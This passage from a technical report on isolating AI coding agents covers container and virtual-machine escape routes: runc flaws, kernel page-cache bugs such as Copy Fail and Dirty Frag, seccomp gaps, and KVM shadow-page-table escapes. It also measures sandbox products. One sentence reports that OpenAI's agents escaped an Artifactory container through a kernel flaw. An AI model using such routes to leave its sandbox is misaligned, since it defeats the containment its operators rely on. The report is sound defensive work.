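Akendo (2025), replying on the mailing list, doubted that most environments were exploitable and asked whether an attacker who could reach runc only through Kubernetes could use the flaws at all. That depends on what the attacker is allowed to submit. The danger is small if a cluster runs only its owner's images, but greater than the official severity of 7.3 suggests if it accepts images from strangers. This is because the maintainers scored the flaws for runc itself and expect a much higher score for Docker or Kubernetes.

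The fix is to install runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 or a later version. Developing it took more than 20 patches, and the maintainers examined every write that runc performs. That review may have caught the remaining mistakes of this kind in runc, but past fixes give reason for doubt. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces CVE-2025-52881 to an incomplete fix for a flaw from 2019. The maintainers already knew such an attack was possible and had publicly discussed addressing it as future work, but they had not finished a broader fix when others reported the flaw. They also contacted the developers of other runtimes and found similar mistakes in youki and crun.

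Docker's own code has the same weakness. Red Hat (2026) describes CVE-2026-42306, a race condition in Docker's command for copying files. A malicious container could redirect a mount to any path on the host and so overwrite host files. Docker fixed this in version 29.5.1. Then, in November, it fixed the flaw in read-only mounts, which involves the same command.

Agent sandboxes create more of these moments than an ordinary server does. A web server's container starts once and may run for weeks. The test harness that Marchand and colleagues used has Docker run each of the model's shell commands in the container, so runc enters the same hostile container repeatedly. Many harnesses also copy files in and out. An operator can avoid much of this by starting one small helper program in the container and sending it commands over a network connection or a pipe. The helper needs no privileges on the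 host, but the harness must still treat its answers as untrusted input.

### Why one kernel flaw can undo every restriction

A container with safe settings and a perfect runtime still depends on the host's kernel, which stores all of the container's restrictions as data. For each process, the kernel keeps a record in its own memory that holds the user ID and capabilities and points to the process's namespaces and seccomp filter.

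A memory flaw can let an attacker change that record. In a use-after-free, a common type, the kernel releases a block of memory but keeps using an old pointer to it. The attacker gets the kernel to store something else in that block, and the next write through the old pointer corrupts the new contents. If the attacker can control how the contents change, the process can end up with root's user ID, all capabilities and the host's namespaces. Later checks still run correctly, but they rely on the false data. One write to the right place can remove the restrictions imposed by the namespaces, the capabilities and the seccomp filter together.

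For this reason, defenders treat a Linux privilege escalation, a flaw that lets an ordinary user become root, as a possible container escape. OpenAI's agents used a kernel flaw to get out of the Artifactory container, though advisories often describe privilege escalations as if they concerned only machines where several people have accounts.

### Copy Fail

The best-known kernel flaws of 2026 let code change files rather than the process records. Linux keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, in the page cache, to avoid reading them from disk again. The whole host has one page cache, and namespaces don't divide it. Two containers that run from the same image usually share the cached copies of its files, and the host can share them too.

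Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which researchers disclosed on 29 April 2026, lets a program change the cached copy of any file it can read. Stanescu (2026), in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, gives its severity as 7.8. An attacker can alter a program that runs with root's rights and become root inside the container. The damage can spread beyond the container because other containers and the host see the altered file if they use it. When Stanescu wrote, the published exploit worked on ordinary hosts, and nobody had published one for escaping a container. Debian's *CVE-2026-31431* now links to a write-up whose URL refers to getting from a Kubernetes pod (a group of containers) to the host.

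The flaw is in AF_ALG, a type of socket that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption code. According to James (2026), the flaw entered Linux with version 4.14, released in 2017. A change in that version made the kernel encrypt data in place instead of copying it first. The fix, which came more than eight years later, goes back to copying, and its author writes in Red Hat's *Bug 2460538 (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) that working in place had no benefit here.

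The attack worked from a default Docker container and needed no added privilege. Docker (2026) tried to close the route before all Linux distributions had a patched kernel, and the attempt shows how far a seccomp filter can go:

1. Version 29.4.2 refused any request for an AF_ALG socket. A filter can do this with the modern system call for creating sockets, because the socket type is a plain number among the arguments.
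2. Linux also has an older call that creates sockets, and it keeps its arguments in memory, where a filter can't read them. Docker therefore blocked the older call completely.
3. That cut off the network for many 32-bit programs, including some games and anything compiled for 32-bit Intel processors with the Go language.
4. Version 29.4.3 allowed the older call again and put the rule into AppArmor and SELinux instead. Both of them check at the point where the kernel creates the socket, whichever call the program used.

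A host that uses neither AppArmor nor SELinux still has the gap, so only a patched kernel closes it everywhere. The same gap appeared again in September, when Docker had to add AppArmor and SELinux rules for another socket type that lets containers communicate with virtual machines on the host. Docker's seccomp filter had blocked that type for some time, but the older call bypassed the filter.

Few programs need AF_ALG. Biggers (2026), a kernel developer, calls it "a massive, largely pointless attack surface" that has regularly caused vulnerabilities since Linux added it in 2010. Its maintainer has since accepted a patch that marks it as deprecated, according to a message on the oss-sec mailing list. Most operators could have blocked it years earlier without losing anything they used.

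### Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and CVE-2026-72018

Dirty Frag followed about a week after Copy Fail and also writes to the page cache, but does so by combining two flaws in networking code. One, CVE-2026-43284, is in the code for IPsec, which many private networks use to encrypt traffic. The other, CVE-2026-43500, is in the code for RxRPC, a protocol for the AFS network filesystem.

The two flaws work under different conditions, so an attacker may be able to use one where the other fails. Red Hat (2026) explains that the IPsec flaw works where ordinary users may create user namespaces, and the RxRPC flaw works on distributions that enable that protocol, such as Ubuntu. The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* states that the RxRPC flaw needs no namespace and warns that the attack still works on hosts where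 the administrator has blocked the module behind Copy Fail. Blocking one module stops one bug but leaves similar mistakes elsewhere in the kernel.

Fragnesia, CVE-2026-46300, is a variant in the code that carries IPsec over TCP connections. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) gives two ways to protect against Fragnesia and the first IPsec flaw until the operator can install a new kernel. The operator can block the IPsec modules, which breaks IPsec, or turn off user namespaces, which may break rootless containers and browser sandboxes. Red Hat's products do not contain the RxRPC flaw.

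CVE-2026-72018 has a narrower precondition, since the attacker needs CAP_NET_ADMIN, the capability for managing networks, over the whole system. Docker doesn't grant this capability by default, but operators often add it for VPN software and network tools. The bug is in SMC-D, which lets virtual machines exchange data through shared memory. According to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, the SMC-D code once ran only on IBM mainframes, and few people had examined it. Recent kernels added a virtual device that makes it available on ordinary PCs and servers. An AI system built by the security company XBOW found that an attacker could turn a stray 16-byte write into root access.

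| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Reach from a default Docker container | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail, CVE-2026-31431 | An AF_ALG socket | Yes, before Docker 29.4.3 | Patched kernel, for example 6.18.22; Docker 29.4.3 as a stopgap |
| Dirty Frag (IPsec), CVE-2026-43284 | A new user namespace | No, while the seccomp filter is on | Patched kernel, for example 6.18.28 |
| Dirty Frag (RxRPC), CVE-2026-43500 | The RxRPC module | Best to assume so where the host offers the module | Patched kernel, for example 6.18.29 |
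| Fragnesia, CVE-2026-46300 | A new user namespace | No, while the seccomp filter is on | The distribution's patched kernel |
| CVE-2026-72018 | CAP_NET_ADMIN over the whole system | No | The kernel patch of July 2026 |

AhnLab's *Linux Kernel Security Update Advisory* lists the kernel versions that fix Dirty Frag. Distributions often add a fix to an older kernel without changing its main version number, so an operator should check the distribution's own notice.

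The column on default containers understates the risk on many real hosts. Kubernetes applies no seccomp filter by default, and privileged mode removes the filter and grants CAP_NET_ADMIN. Either setting changes some of the column's answers from no to yes.

### What the default filter removes

Docker's default filter has to work for everybody's programs, so it is permissive. It blocked 44 of more than 300 system calls according to *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers*, a 2017 study. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared that figure with Docker's current profile in May 2026 and judged that it still held. They counted 361 calls that the profile allows by name without any condition, and 426 when they included those it allows only in some cases, such as when a container has a particular capability. These counts don't match the 2017 total because Linux has gained calls since then and the profile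 lists some that exist only on certain processors.

The number of calls is a poor measure of safety. The blocked calls include several that attackers have found especially useful, such as those for mounting filesystems, loading kernel modules and creating namespaces. A single permitted call can also expose a great deal of code. For example, the call that creates a socket gave access to AF_ALG, RxRPC and dozens of other protocols. In November 2026 Docker began to block obsolete socket types in its default profiles.

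Google has some of the best evidence on which parts of the kernel to remove, because it pays outside researchers for working Linux exploits through a programme now called kernelCTF. In 2023 it reported that about 60% of the exploits it had received used io_uring, a newer interface that speeds up reading and writing. Google then turned io_uring off in ChromeOS and on its own servers, and blocked Android apps from using it. This stopped exploits that needed io_uring from working on those systems, including any that relied on unreported bugs, but didn't affect the other 40%. The figures also reflect where researchers chose to look, since they tend to go where others have already found bugs and earned money.

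An agent's system calls are hard to predict, and blocking common features soon makes the sandbox useless, so the operator can't tighten the filter as far as the operator of a single known program can. The operator can still block rare features with little effect on the agent. Very few coding tasks, for example, need a socket for encryption or for the Andrew File System.

### User namespaces help and hurt

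A user namespace can map root in the container to an ordinary user on the host. This would have stopped attacks through two of the three runc flaws of November 2025, because the sensitive files in /proc belong to the host's root, and root in the container no longer counts as that user. The mapping also limits the damage from a careless mount, because a program that escapes into the host's filesystem has few rights there.

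User namespaces also expose more of the kernel. On most systems an ordinary user can create one and become root within it, with full capabilities over whatever belongs to that namespace. The user can then set up a private network and configure its firewall, packet scheduling or IPsec, which runs the same kernel code that the real administrator uses. For years only root could call that code, so a bug in it gave an attacker nothing they didn't already have. User namespaces let ordinary users exploit those bugs to gain privileges. Andronchik and Lokhmakov list CVE-2022-0185, CVE-2023-32233 and CVE-2024-1086 as privilege escalations of this kind, and the IPsec half of Dirty Frag is another.

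A defender can get most of the benefit of user namespaces while avoiding most of the added risk by controlling who creates them. The Docker service can create one for each container as it starts, and the seccomp filter can then stop the code inside from creating more. The code gets a weakened root account and no new route to the privileged kernel code. This protection also depends on the operator not adding capabilities such as CAP_NET_ADMIN, which would reopen part of that route.

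This compromise is harder with rootless containers, because a user without root access must be able to create user namespaces to run them. The set-up that the runc maintainers recommend to protect against CVE-2025-52881 therefore needs the feature that Red Hat suggests turning off to protect against Dirty Frag. Red Hat's setting caps the number of user namespaces at zero, even for root, so it would also break containers for which the Docker service creates the namespace. An operator who depends on user namespaces should instead block the IPsec modules, if nothing on the host uses them, and install the new kernel quickly.

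On a machine that only runs sandboxes, nobody but the operator should have an account, so there is little reason to let ordinary processes create namespaces. On a developer's laptop, the browser needs namespaces for its own sandbox, so turning them off would reduce one risk but add another by weakening that sandbox.

### Is a container a security boundary?

The security company Depthfirst warned in 2026 that "Containers are no longer a security boundary", Cybernews reported. It argues that every container shares the host's kernel, researchers keep finding serious kernel flaws, distributions are slow to ship the fixes, and AI models can now write an exploit soon after a flaw becomes public. Depthfirst advises moving untrusted programs to microVMs. It sells AI security tools and so has an interest in alarming people, but its first two points are plainly true.

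Some container developers hold a milder version of this view. LXC, an older container system, does not treat an escape as a security issue if the container runs without a user namespace, because the project considers such containers inherently insecure. The runc maintainers, however, evidently expect some security from the container boundary, since they treated each of the three escapes as a high-severity vulnerability and spent months on the repair.

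A container with modest hardening could have withstood all five kernel flaws in the table, even on an unpatched kernel. Docker's default seccomp filter stops a container from reaching the two that need a new user namespace, and its default capability list does the same for CVE-2026-72018. Copy Fail and the RxRPC flaw each need an unusual type of socket. An AppArmor or SELinux rule that allowed only ordinary network and local sockets would have blocked both, even if the operator had never heard of either bug.

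Naming a rule that would have stopped these five flaws is partly hindsight, and it is easy because all five are in code that most programs never use. No such rule exists for flaws in the code that handles ordinary files, memory or TCP connections, because a container would be useless without those. Depthfirst says that CVE-2026-80521, a flaw it disclosed in August, lets attackers escape containers, and that the latest Ubuntu release still had no patch for it when the company issued its warning. Hardening reduces the number of kernel flaws that code in a container can reach, but an attacker needs only one, and nobody knows how many are left.

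Much of the disagreement over whether a container is a security boundary comes from using "boundary" in two senses. A container is a boundary in the sense that code isn't supposed to cross it and usually can't. But it is a poor boundary to rely on alone when a skilled attacker may have written the code and the host holds something worth stealing. Both conditions apply to the coding service in the worked threat model, so it can't use a container as its only barrier, however well hardened.

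## How much of the host do virtual machines and userspace kernels expose?

A guest in a virtual machine or under a userspace kernel still causes host code to run whenever it uses a disk or network. To judge how strong the boundary is, a defender has to know which host code runs, how much of its input the guest controls, and what an attacker would gain by exploiting that code.

### From guest mode to KVM and back

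Some older virtual machines ran the guest's kernel in user mode. Each time it tried a privileged instruction, the processor trapped into the VMM, which imitated the effect. MIT calls this "trap-and-emulate" and notes that the many traps made it slow. The guest mode of modern processors (non-root mode) removes most of those traps. With KVM it works like this:

1. The VMM asks KVM to create a virtual machine and sets aside some of its own memory to serve as the guest's physical memory.
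2. The VMM makes a system call that tells KVM to run a virtual processor. KVM executes a special instruction, and the real processor saves the host's privileged state, loads the guest's, and enters guest mode.
3. The guest runs directly on the processor. Its programs call its own kernel, and the host takes no part.
4. When the guest does something that the hardware can't handle alone, such as using a virtual device, the processor exits. It saves the guest's state, restores the host's, and jumps into KVM.
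5. KVM deals with the exit if it can. Otherwise it returns to the VMM with a description of what the guest wanted. The VMM does the work and goes back to step 2.

The second set of page tables protects the host's memory. If a hostile guest kernel edits its own page table to point at another guest's memory, the processor finds no entry for that memory in the second set, and the access causes an exit.

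Most of the attack surface is therefore in steps 4 and 5. KVM handles exits in the host's kernel mode, and a serious bug there could give the guest control of the host without involving the VMM. KVM also emulates some hardware itself, such as the interrupt controller, because going to the VMM each time would be slow. gVisor's developers point out that such code can be more complex than a simple system call, and that exploiting it is just as dangerous.

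### How a virtual device takes requests

Most virtual disks and network cards follow a standard called virtio, in which the guest's driver and the device share a queue in the guest's memory. To send a packet:

1. The driver writes a descriptor into the queue, giving the packet's address and length.
2. The driver writes to the device's notification register. This causes an exit, and KVM wakes the VMM thread that serves the device.
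3. The VMM reads the descriptor, checks that the packet lies inside the guest's memory, and fetches it.
4. The VMM writes the packet to a tap device, a virtual network card that leads into the host kernel's networking code.
5. The VMM marks the descriptor as used and has KVM interrupt the guest.

One notification can cover many descriptors, which reduces the number of exits. The guest can write anything to the queue, including an address outside its own memory, a length that overflows a calculation, or a chain of descriptors that loops forever. It can also change a descriptor between the VMM's check and its use, so the VMM has to copy each value once, then check and use the copy. If the VMM gets this wrong, the guest may be able to corrupt the VMM's memory.

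Some VMMs use vhost, which lets the host kernel read the queue directly. This is faster, but kernel code then handles the hostile input, and a jail around the VMM can't contain a bug in that code.

### What Firecracker leaves out and what the jailer takes away

Firecracker has fewer places for such mistakes. According to MIT, its devices are a network card, a disk, a keyboard and a serial port. It loads the guest's kernel into memory and starts it, so it has no BIOS, and it emulates only the few instructions it must. It also offers vsock, a direct channel between guest and host. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent job its own microVM and uses vsock so that the host can choose which channels to offer the guest.

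The jailer confines the VMM in a fixed order:

1. While it still has root's privileges, it sets up control groups and namespaces and makes one folder the top of the filesystem that the process can see.
2. It switches to an ordinary user account.
3. It replaces itself with the Firecracker program, which inherits only the rights that are left.
4. Firecracker then puts a seccomp filter on its own threads.

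According to *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020), the system-call filter recommended at that time checked the arguments of permitted calls as well as the call numbers. An attacker who takes over a jailed Firecracker process gets the guest's disk file, its network device, its connection to KVM and the permitted system calls. The attacker needs another flaw to reach anything else on the host.

The jailer provides this second barrier only if the operator uses it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested e2b, a product that runs agents' code in Firecracker, and found that the VMM process had every Linux capability. It would not have had them all if the jailer had moved it to an ordinary account. An attacker who broke into e2b's VMM would still face the seccomp filter but would already have root's privileges.

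### How the Sentry answers a call

gVisor's default method of intercepting system calls is called Systrap. A seccomp filter makes the host kernel send the program a signal instead of running the call, and a small handler passes the call's number and arguments to the Sentry. With the KVM option, the program runs in guest user mode, and the processor delivers the call to the Sentry. That option needs hardware virtualization, and gVisor's introduction to its security says it is generally slower than Systrap inside another virtual machine, which is where many people who rent cloud servers would run it.

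The Sentry does the work and puts the result in the program's registers. How much it needs from the host depends on the call:

- **Memory.** The Sentry asks the host for 16 MB at a time and divides it up itself. Anjali and colleagues calculate that a program's request for 1 GB leads to 64 host calls.
- **Pipes.** If one sandboxed process waits for data from another, the Sentry moves the data itself but may ask the host to put a thread to sleep and wake it again.
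- **Networking.** The Sentry has its own network code. It keeps track of connections, builds the packets and writes them to a virtual Ethernet device.
- **Files.** Once the Sentry has a descriptor from the Gofer, it can read, write and map the file without asking again, as gVisor's *Resource Model* explains. Several sandboxes can share one copy of a mapped file in the host's memory, which saves space but doesn't rule out leaks through timing.

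An operator can make file access stricter by having the Gofer carry out every operation, or looser with a setting called directfs, which lets the Sentry open files itself. Anyone who relies on the separation between Sentry and Gofer needs to know whether directfs is enabled.

The Sentry mainly needs host calls to read from and write to descriptors it already has open, copy and close descriptors, coordinate its threads, set timers and handle signals. Its filter blocks calls that would start a program or make a network connection on the host. The operator can turn on host networking for speed, but this lets the Sentry create host sockets, which exposes more of the host kernel.

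The Copy Fail exploit reached the host's page cache from inside a container. Andronchik and Lokhmakov explain that in a microVM, a flaw of this kind matters only if the guest's own kernel has it, so an attacker could become root in the guest but would still be confined to it. In gVisor, the exploit largely fails because the Sentry doesn't pass the request on.

### Five products on one host

In a May 2026 preprint, Andronchik and Lokhmakov tried to quantify these differences. They installed five products on one physical server running Ubuntu, left each in its default configuration, and ran the same two workloads in each. The light workload ran a trivial command 100 times, and the heavy one loaded and used two of Python's numerical libraries 100 times. During these runs, they recorded the system calls that each sandbox's host process made. They also read the seccomp filters and tried, from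 inside each sandbox, to reach the 14 kernel features known from past exploits, which they call "primitives".

| Product and engine | Kinds of host call, light / heavy | Calls the filter permits | Primitives reached, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor, a microVM) | 5 / 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads; size not known | 12 |
| e2b (Firecracker, a microVM) | 13 / 13 | 55 | 7 |
| microsandbox (libkrun, a microVM) | 22 / 25 | No filter | 11 |
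| gVisor | 33 / 41 | 84 | 5 |
| Daytona (runc, a container) | 57 / 62 | No filter | 11 |

As expected, the microVMs made the fewest host calls, followed by gVisor and then the container. The microVMs also made few new kinds of call under the heavier load, because the guest kernel handled the extra work. The order differs in the other columns. Cloud Hypervisor is best on host calls and worst on primitives, while gVisor is fourth on host calls and best on primitives. The preprint deliberately gives no overall ranking.

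The researchers also used 28 probes to look for facts about the host that leak into the sandbox, since an attacker who knows the exact kernel and hardware can choose an exploit more easily. Microsandbox and e2b leaked none, arrakis leaked one (the processor model), and gVisor leaked two (the amount of memory and the machine's product name). Daytona leaked ten, including the kernel version, the processor's microcode revision and the serial numbers of the disks.

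### Which hardening an operator can add

The preprint checks seven ordinary Linux defences on the process that runs each sandbox: seccomp, AppArmor, SELinux, a user namespace, reduced capabilities, a flag that stops a process from gaining privileges when it starts another program, and a limit on the number of processes. It did not test SELinux because the server used AppArmor.

| Product | On by default | Impossible without changing the source code |
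|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Seccomp, reduced capabilities, privilege flag, process limit | AppArmor |
| e2b | Seccomp, privilege flag | None |
| arrakis | Seccomp | None |
| Daytona | Reduced capabilities, on the start-up process only | Seccomp, AppArmor, user namespace, privilege flag, process limit |
| microsandbox | None | None |

gVisor's four defaults don't make it four times as hardened as arrakis. For gVisor they are part of the main boundary, whereas a microVM has them in addition to the hypervisor. Microsandbox is the weakest of the microVMs in this respect. If a guest took over its VMM, no seccomp filter would limit what the attacker could ask of the host kernel, unless the operator had added one.

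The empty cells in the right-hand column are less certain than they look. The researchers read the products' source code to see whether an operator could add each defence, but mostly didn't test whether the sandbox still ran with it. They were least sure about user namespaces, because a VMM may lose access to KVM inside one.

### What the preprint's numbers measure

The primitives column is the easiest to misread because it doesn't show which kernel handles each feature. When a program in a microVM creates a user namespace or sets up io_uring, the guest's kernel handles the request. In gVisor, the Sentry either handles it or refuses. Only Daytona lets the program reach the host's kernel. So although microsandbox and Daytona both score 11, a flaw in one of these features would give an attacker control of the guest in microsandbox and of the host in Daytona.

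The configuration of e2b's guest kernel and image is more likely to explain Firecracker's low score than the tight seccomp filter that the preprint credits. The filter can't be the main reason, because it applies to the VMM's threads on the host and doesn't affect calls that a program makes to the guest's kernel. The preprint itself says elsewhere that kernel flaws affect microVMs only through the guest kernel. The device files it tested also normally belong to the guest's kernel, so the preprint is wrong to conclude from them that a guest can reach the host's drivers.

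Access to KVM is one primitive in a microVM that does matter to the host. Programs in arrakis can open KVM's device file, so they could probably start a virtual machine inside the virtual machine. The researchers confirmed with three harmless queries that a working KVM responds, but didn't try to create a nested virtual machine. Nested virtualization requires the host's KVM to emulate the processor's virtualization instructions for the guest. The emulation code is intricate, and an ordinary guest can't run it. Few agents need nested virtualization, and an operator can turn it off.

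The count of host calls treats all calls as equal, but Linux programs control KVM through a single call, ioctl, whatever the operation. Cloud Hypervisor's score of 5 may be partly due to its disk device, which by default uses io_uring, an interface that lets a program request many kinds of operation through very few calls. The count also leaves out work that the host does without a system call. KVM can handle an exit by itself, and after the VMM has written a packet to the tap device, the host's networking code may still filter, route and forward it. Neither workload was designed to test the network, so the results barely reflect this part of the attack surface.

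Both workloads were also harmless. An attacker in Daytona can try every system call the kernel has, not just the 57 kinds that a trivial command needed. An attacker in a microVM can't choose the VMM's calls until they have broken into it. The observed calls describe the exposure before that break-in, and the number of calls the VMM's filter allows is the better measure afterward.

Daytona runs its containers in privileged mode, so it represents containers in general poorly. A container with Docker's default settings would have a system-call filter and would reach fewer of the 14 primitives, though nobody measured how many here. That filter still permits several times as many calls as Firecracker's or gVisor's, and an attacker in the container can make them from the start.

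### How much of the host's kernel runs

In 2020, Anjali and colleagues ran four benchmarks, for computation, networking, memory and file writing, each lasting ten minutes. They used a coverage tool to record which lines of the host's kernel, out of 806,318, ran at least once.

| Set-up | Host calls permitted | Host kernel lines run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux process | All | 63,163 |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 |
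| Linux container | All except 44 | 90,595 |
| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 |

By this measure gVisor is no better than a container, and Firecracker runs only about 15% fewer lines of host kernel code than a container, although both permit a small fraction of the system calls. Firecracker uses KVM's code, and a container uses almost none of it. The researchers ran gVisor with its KVM option, so it uses some of that code too. gVisor also has the same networking and layered filesystem setup as a container, and the host checks its packets even though the Sentry has already built them.

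A second study, *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021), counted the host kernel functions that each platform used. Firecracker used the most, ahead of the much larger QEMU, while Cloud Hypervisor used very few. The study suggested that Cloud Hypervisor used so few because it was unfinished, but Cloud Hypervisor also made the fewest kinds of host call in 2026, so its design may be part of the reason.

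These results are further evidence against judging a sandbox by its number of permitted calls, but weaker evidence that gVisor is no safer than a container. Coverage shows which lines ran, but not what controlled their inputs. In the memory benchmark, the container ran the kernel's main mapping function more than a million times, while gVisor ran it 5,382 times and Firecracker 3,741. All three ran much the same lines, but in the container the program controlled the arguments and timing of each call, which many kernel exploits depend on.

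Measuring coverage with benign benchmarks also makes containers look safer than they are. The benchmarks ran about 11% of the kernel's lines, but a hostile program in a container would look for bugs in the rest. No file or memory benchmark would have used the encryption sockets behind Copy Fail. The Sentry can't normally create host sockets, so even an attacker who took it over normally couldn't reach that code. Anjali and colleagues acknowledge that small benchmarks give only a hint about security, and both gVisor and Firecracker have changed considerably since 2020. For example, their filters now permit 84 and 55 system calls, respectively.

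These studies measure how much code is exposed, not how many exploitable bugs it contains, so they can't show how many times stronger a microVM is than a container. Andronchik and Lokhmakov note that Firecracker had two escape-class vulnerabilities in 2026 despite having the smallest filter they measured.

### Is it the virtualization or the narrow interface?

*Say Goodbye to Virtualization for a Safer Cloud* (Williams, Koller and Lum, 2018) argues that a virtual machine's strong isolation comes from its simple interface to the host, rather than from the hardware, as people often assume. A process that brought its own network code and filesystem as libraries could limit itself to the same simple requests that a virtual machine makes, such as sending a packet or reading a block. It would then need less of the host's kernel, and would not need KVM.

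To test this, they built one small web server in four ways and counted the distinct host kernel functions that ran while each version served a single page. They measured speed separately, using an encrypted version of the server.

| How the server ran | Kernel functions used | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Process using the host's network code | 530 | 4,250 |
| Virtual machine with KVM | 443 | 2,820 |
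| Process with its own network code | 353 | 2,988 |
| Virtual machine emulated in software, without KVM | 268 | 386 |

Moving the network code out of the kernel cut the count by a third, to well below the KVM virtual machine's. The two virtual machines ran the same image, so most of the difference between the emulated machine's 268 and the KVM machine's 443 comes from using KVM. But the emulated machine was far too slow to be practical.

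The experiment covers one request to one program, and Williams and colleagues accept that the expected number of vulnerabilities would be a better measure than the number of functions. They also assume that a seccomp filter or similar mechanism restricts the process to its narrow interface. gVisor roughly puts their argument into practice, and its developers likewise warn against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system more secure. The preprint's results for arrakis support this warning, because arrakis has hardware virtualization but nested KVM widens the interface again.

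Virtualization still has a practical advantage that is underrated in the argument. A virtual machine provides a narrow interface to an unmodified Linux kernel, which thousands of people already maintain. Without one, somebody has to reimplement the missing parts of the kernel and keep them correct. Williams and colleagues raise this problem and hope that programming-language communities will do the work or that existing kernels can supply the parts. Google has done much of this work for gVisor, which still lacks some features.

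### What the stronger boundaries cost

Anjali and colleagues found that pure computation ran at about the same speed in all four set-ups, because a program that only calculates rarely needs the kernel. Isolation adds more overhead to starting up, opening files and using the network.

*Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, but doesn't report a measurement of its own. That is fast enough to give each job a new virtual machine. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running in gVisor, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds to open a network connection and a 20 to 40% overhead on sequential file reads. Those agents spent 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each answer from the model, so the delay hardly mattered. The file overhead would matter much more for a coding agent that compiles a large project.

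Containers also add overhead. *Sandlock* (2026) found that Redis, an in-memory database, ran in Docker at about 76% of its unconfined speed, and the slowest 1% of requests took roughly three times as long. The paper promotes a rival tool and tested on a single workstation, so the figures may not carry over to a server.

gVisor's main cost in compatibility is the Linux features it lacks. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that it refuses io_uring, for example. That removes a dangerous feature, but a program that requires io_uring won't run. A microVM has a real Linux kernel and avoids most such problems, though the software around it can cause others. *SideKernel* (2026) put five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on macOS through 23 tests of everyday tasks. Docker Sandboxes and the paper's own product passed 19, and SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. The paper warns against generalising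 from the totals, partly because the products have different purposes. Shuru, for instance, expects the agent to stay on the host and send only its tool runs into the sandbox.

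## How have virtual machines been escaped?

A guest can escape a virtual machine through a flaw in KVM, in the VMM, or in other host code that handles its requests. It can also escape when that code works correctly if the operator has shared something with the guest that gives it access to the host. Researchers reported cases of all four kinds in 2026.

Researchers have used some of the reported flaws to run code on a host from inside a guest. Others have only been shown to cause a memory error, which, according to an advisory, an attacker might be able to exploit.

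### Why nested virtualization brings back old code

Nested virtualization lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Someone who rents a virtual server might use this feature to test a hypervisor or start microVMs.

Nested virtualization, in which a guest runs its own hypervisor, makes the host's work harder. The processor's second set of page tables translates a guest's physical addresses into real ones, but an inner guest needs one more translation because its hypervisor's physical memory is itself guest memory. The processor can't do both steps, so KVM computes the combined translation in advance and stores it in its own tables, called shadow page tables. KVM has to keep these consistent with the outer guest's tables, which the outer guest can change at any time.

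KVM used shadow page tables for every guest before processors supported a second set of page tables. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told SC Media that most deployments now skip the shadow-table code, and that it went 16 years with minimal review because nested virtualization is optional. An operator who turns on nested virtualization lets the guest reach that code again.

### Januscape and Zapscape

Hyunwoo Kim found two ways to attack the host through the shadow tables. *Januscape* (Kim, 2026) describes CVE-2026-53359, a use-after-free that a guest can trigger by its own actions on both Intel and AMD hosts.

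KVM reuses shadow pages where it can. Xakep explains that when KVM searched for one to reuse, it compared the guest page number but did not check the shadow page's role, which records its purpose and attributes. KVM could therefore choose the wrong page and lose track of what pointed to it. After freeing the page, KVM kept using memory that the kernel might have reassigned. The fix adds one line that makes KVM compare the role as well.

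The attacker needs nested virtualization and root in the guest. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* also specifies privileged access. People who rent a virtual server normally have root, and so do many coding agents, which need it to install software. The attack doesn't involve the VMM, so running a small VMM in a tight jail doesn't protect against it.

Kim published a program that crashes the host, along with every other virtual machine on it. He says that a second, unreleased exploit runs code on the host as root. This claim has some support, as The Hacker News (2026) reports that Kim used the exploit in kvmCTF, Google's controlled contest for attacks on KVM, and that Google paid him for it.

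Kernel developers had already fixed a mismatch in page numbers in nearby code but left a similar hole open, according to the official description reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026). A March 2026 message on Openwall had also shown a guest crashing the host and corrupting its kernel's memory through the shadow-table code, and warned that this might help an attacker escape.

Kim's *Zapscape* later described another use-after-free, CVE-2026-64561, in the code that reclaims shadow pages when KVM has too many. It has a different cause from Januscape but the same preconditions, except that on Intel processors the host must also offer the guest both four-level and five-level versions of the second page tables. The flaw had been in Linux since July 2020.

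The published Zapscape exploit goes further than the one for Januscape because it runs code as root on the host. It was demonstrated on an AMD processor emulated in software, and Kim says an attacker would have to adapt it to a real cloud server, which he doesn't consider difficult. The host in his demonstration runs Linux 7.1.3, which already included the Januscape fix. Installing that fix alone therefore didn't protect a host from Zapscape, but turning off nested virtualization blocked both attacks.

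Some products enable nested virtualization by default. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that programs in arrakis could open a working KVM device and that arrakis runs them as root by default. A default arrakis sandbox on an unpatched host therefore appears to meet both of Januscape's preconditions, though nobody has reported trying the exploit there.

### ITScape, which does not need nesting

On ARM processors, KVM emulates an interrupt controller whose Interrupt Translation Service directs device interrupts to the right virtual processor. Kim's *ITScape* reports a race condition in KVM's emulation of this service, CVE-2026-46316, that lets a guest run code in the host's kernel.

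The attacker needs kernel privileges in the guest, and only ARM hosts with kernel code from April 2024 or later are affected. The remedy Kim gives is the kernel patch of June 2026. Turning off nested virtualization probably wouldn't help, since Kim doesn't list it as a precondition.

The public exploit is a slightly weaker demonstration than it seems, because it runs on an emulated ARM machine and a program on the host sets up the guest and some of the conditions for the attack. In a real cloud, the guest would have to create those conditions itself. Kim says he has a private exploit that does this. He also expects more flaws of the same kind, and advises checking whether a guest can trigger each one without help from the host.

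### Flaws in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor

A flaw in the VMM initially gives an attacker less access than a flaw in KVM, because the VMM is an ordinary process with only the rights the operator allows it.

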